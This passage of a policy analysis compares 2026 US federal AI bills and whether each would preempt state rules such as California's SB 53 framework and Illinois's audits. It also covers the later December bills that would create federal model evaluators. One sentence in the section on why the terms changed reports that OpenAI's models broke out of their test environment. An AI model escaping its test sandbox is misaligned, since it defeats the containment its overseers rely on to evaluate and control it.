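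The bill went to two House committees the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

### Three state rules under each proposal

The table shows what each federal proposal would have done to three kinds of state rule. The last row covers the three bills in Congress in December 2026.

| Federal proposal | SB 53's published framework | SB 315's yearly audit | A chatbot rule to protect children |
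|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Falls, with no replacement | Would have fallen, with no replacement | Falls if the law singles out AI |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Falls for three years; a federal framework replaces it | Falls for three years; a stricter federal audit replaces it | Survives if a company can comply without changing how it builds the model, otherwise doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably falls for good; a federal framework replaces it for most large developers | Probably falls for good; a very similar audit replaces it for most large developers | Survives |
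| The December 2026 bills | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The June draft would preempt SB 53's framework because the framework describes how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it, which the draft counts as development. California might keep the parts on responding to incidents after release, but they would be of little use on their own.

The child safety rule is the safest from preemption. In July the sponsors explicitly exempted laws protecting minors, although the three subjects in the clause would hardly have covered a chatbot rule anyway. The sponsors had good political reasons to remove any doubt, since child safety advocates had opposed the June draft and Congress was offering them nothing in return.

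### Preemption in the Senate

In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, openly sought a single national standard. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who had opposed the 2022 privacy bill, took a less direct approach. Their Future of AI Innovation Act would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and have it help federal agencies develop voluntary best practices.

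The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argued that this would let federal agencies occupy the field of AI regulation and so displace state laws by implication. That seems unlikely, because voluntary advice leaves states plenty of room to regulate. If agencies later made the advice binding, companies would have a better argument, but a court would still want evidence that Congress meant to exclude the states.

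In October, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would have had more influence than a draft from two fairly junior House members, because Thune leads the Senate's Republicans and Cruz and Klobuchar come from different parties. The senators' bill was not among the serious frontier AI bills in Congress in early December.

### The bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on December 4, describes three federal AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

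Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a licence for each advanced model before its release. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for testing.

Hashim and colleagues consider the third, the SAFE AI Act, the strongest. It is a discussion draft from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities and require people to oversee the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

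Except for the power to issue emergency orders, most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. The delay would do more harm if the bill displaced state laws immediately. With those laws still in force, developers would have to keep publishing frameworks and reporting incidents while the federal government hired its evaluators, and Illinois's audits would begin in 2028 as planned.

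A federal floor wouldn't settle every conflict. If Commerce licensed a model under the MONITOR Act and a state then banned it, the developer would argue that the state was overruling a federal decision. Congress could prevent that argument by specifying that a federal licence doesn't limit what states may prohibit.

### Why the terms changed

The state laws don't explain why preemption disappeared from these bills. Much of the text of the June draft and the July bill came from those laws, yet both would have overridden them. If having three state laws had been enough to prevent preemption, Trahan would not have agreed to a ceiling. The laws did make a ceiling harder to justify. In 2025 supporters of preemption offered the states nothing in exchange, but once California, New York and Illinois had rules in place, any Democrat who agreed to override them had to show that the federal rules were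 at least as good.

Dangerous models changed the debate about federal rules. Mythos led Trahan to negotiate and parts of the administration to take the risks more seriously. In June, days before the Great American AI Act appeared, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal tests of new models' hacking abilities. The FRONTIER Act appeared the same week OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, and one of the bill's Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited such a breakout as a reason to pass it.

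But when a technology becomes more frightening, people want stronger federal rules, which Congress can pass with or without preemption. The Democrats' victory in November is a better explanation for dropping preemption, because they no longer need to give up state laws to get a bill through a Republican House. Obernolte, who wanted preemption most, is not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

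The administration's position had also changed. In December 2025 it wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with its policy. A year later, Hashim and colleagues report, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They describe the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of what the administration was already doing. Since the administration demands audits itself, it can hardly object that Illinois's audit requirement is too burdensome, though it could still argue that only the federal government should require audits.

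Preemption could return as a concession to win Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and the other two bills had none. All three will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will choose which bills reach a vote but will still need Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override his veto.
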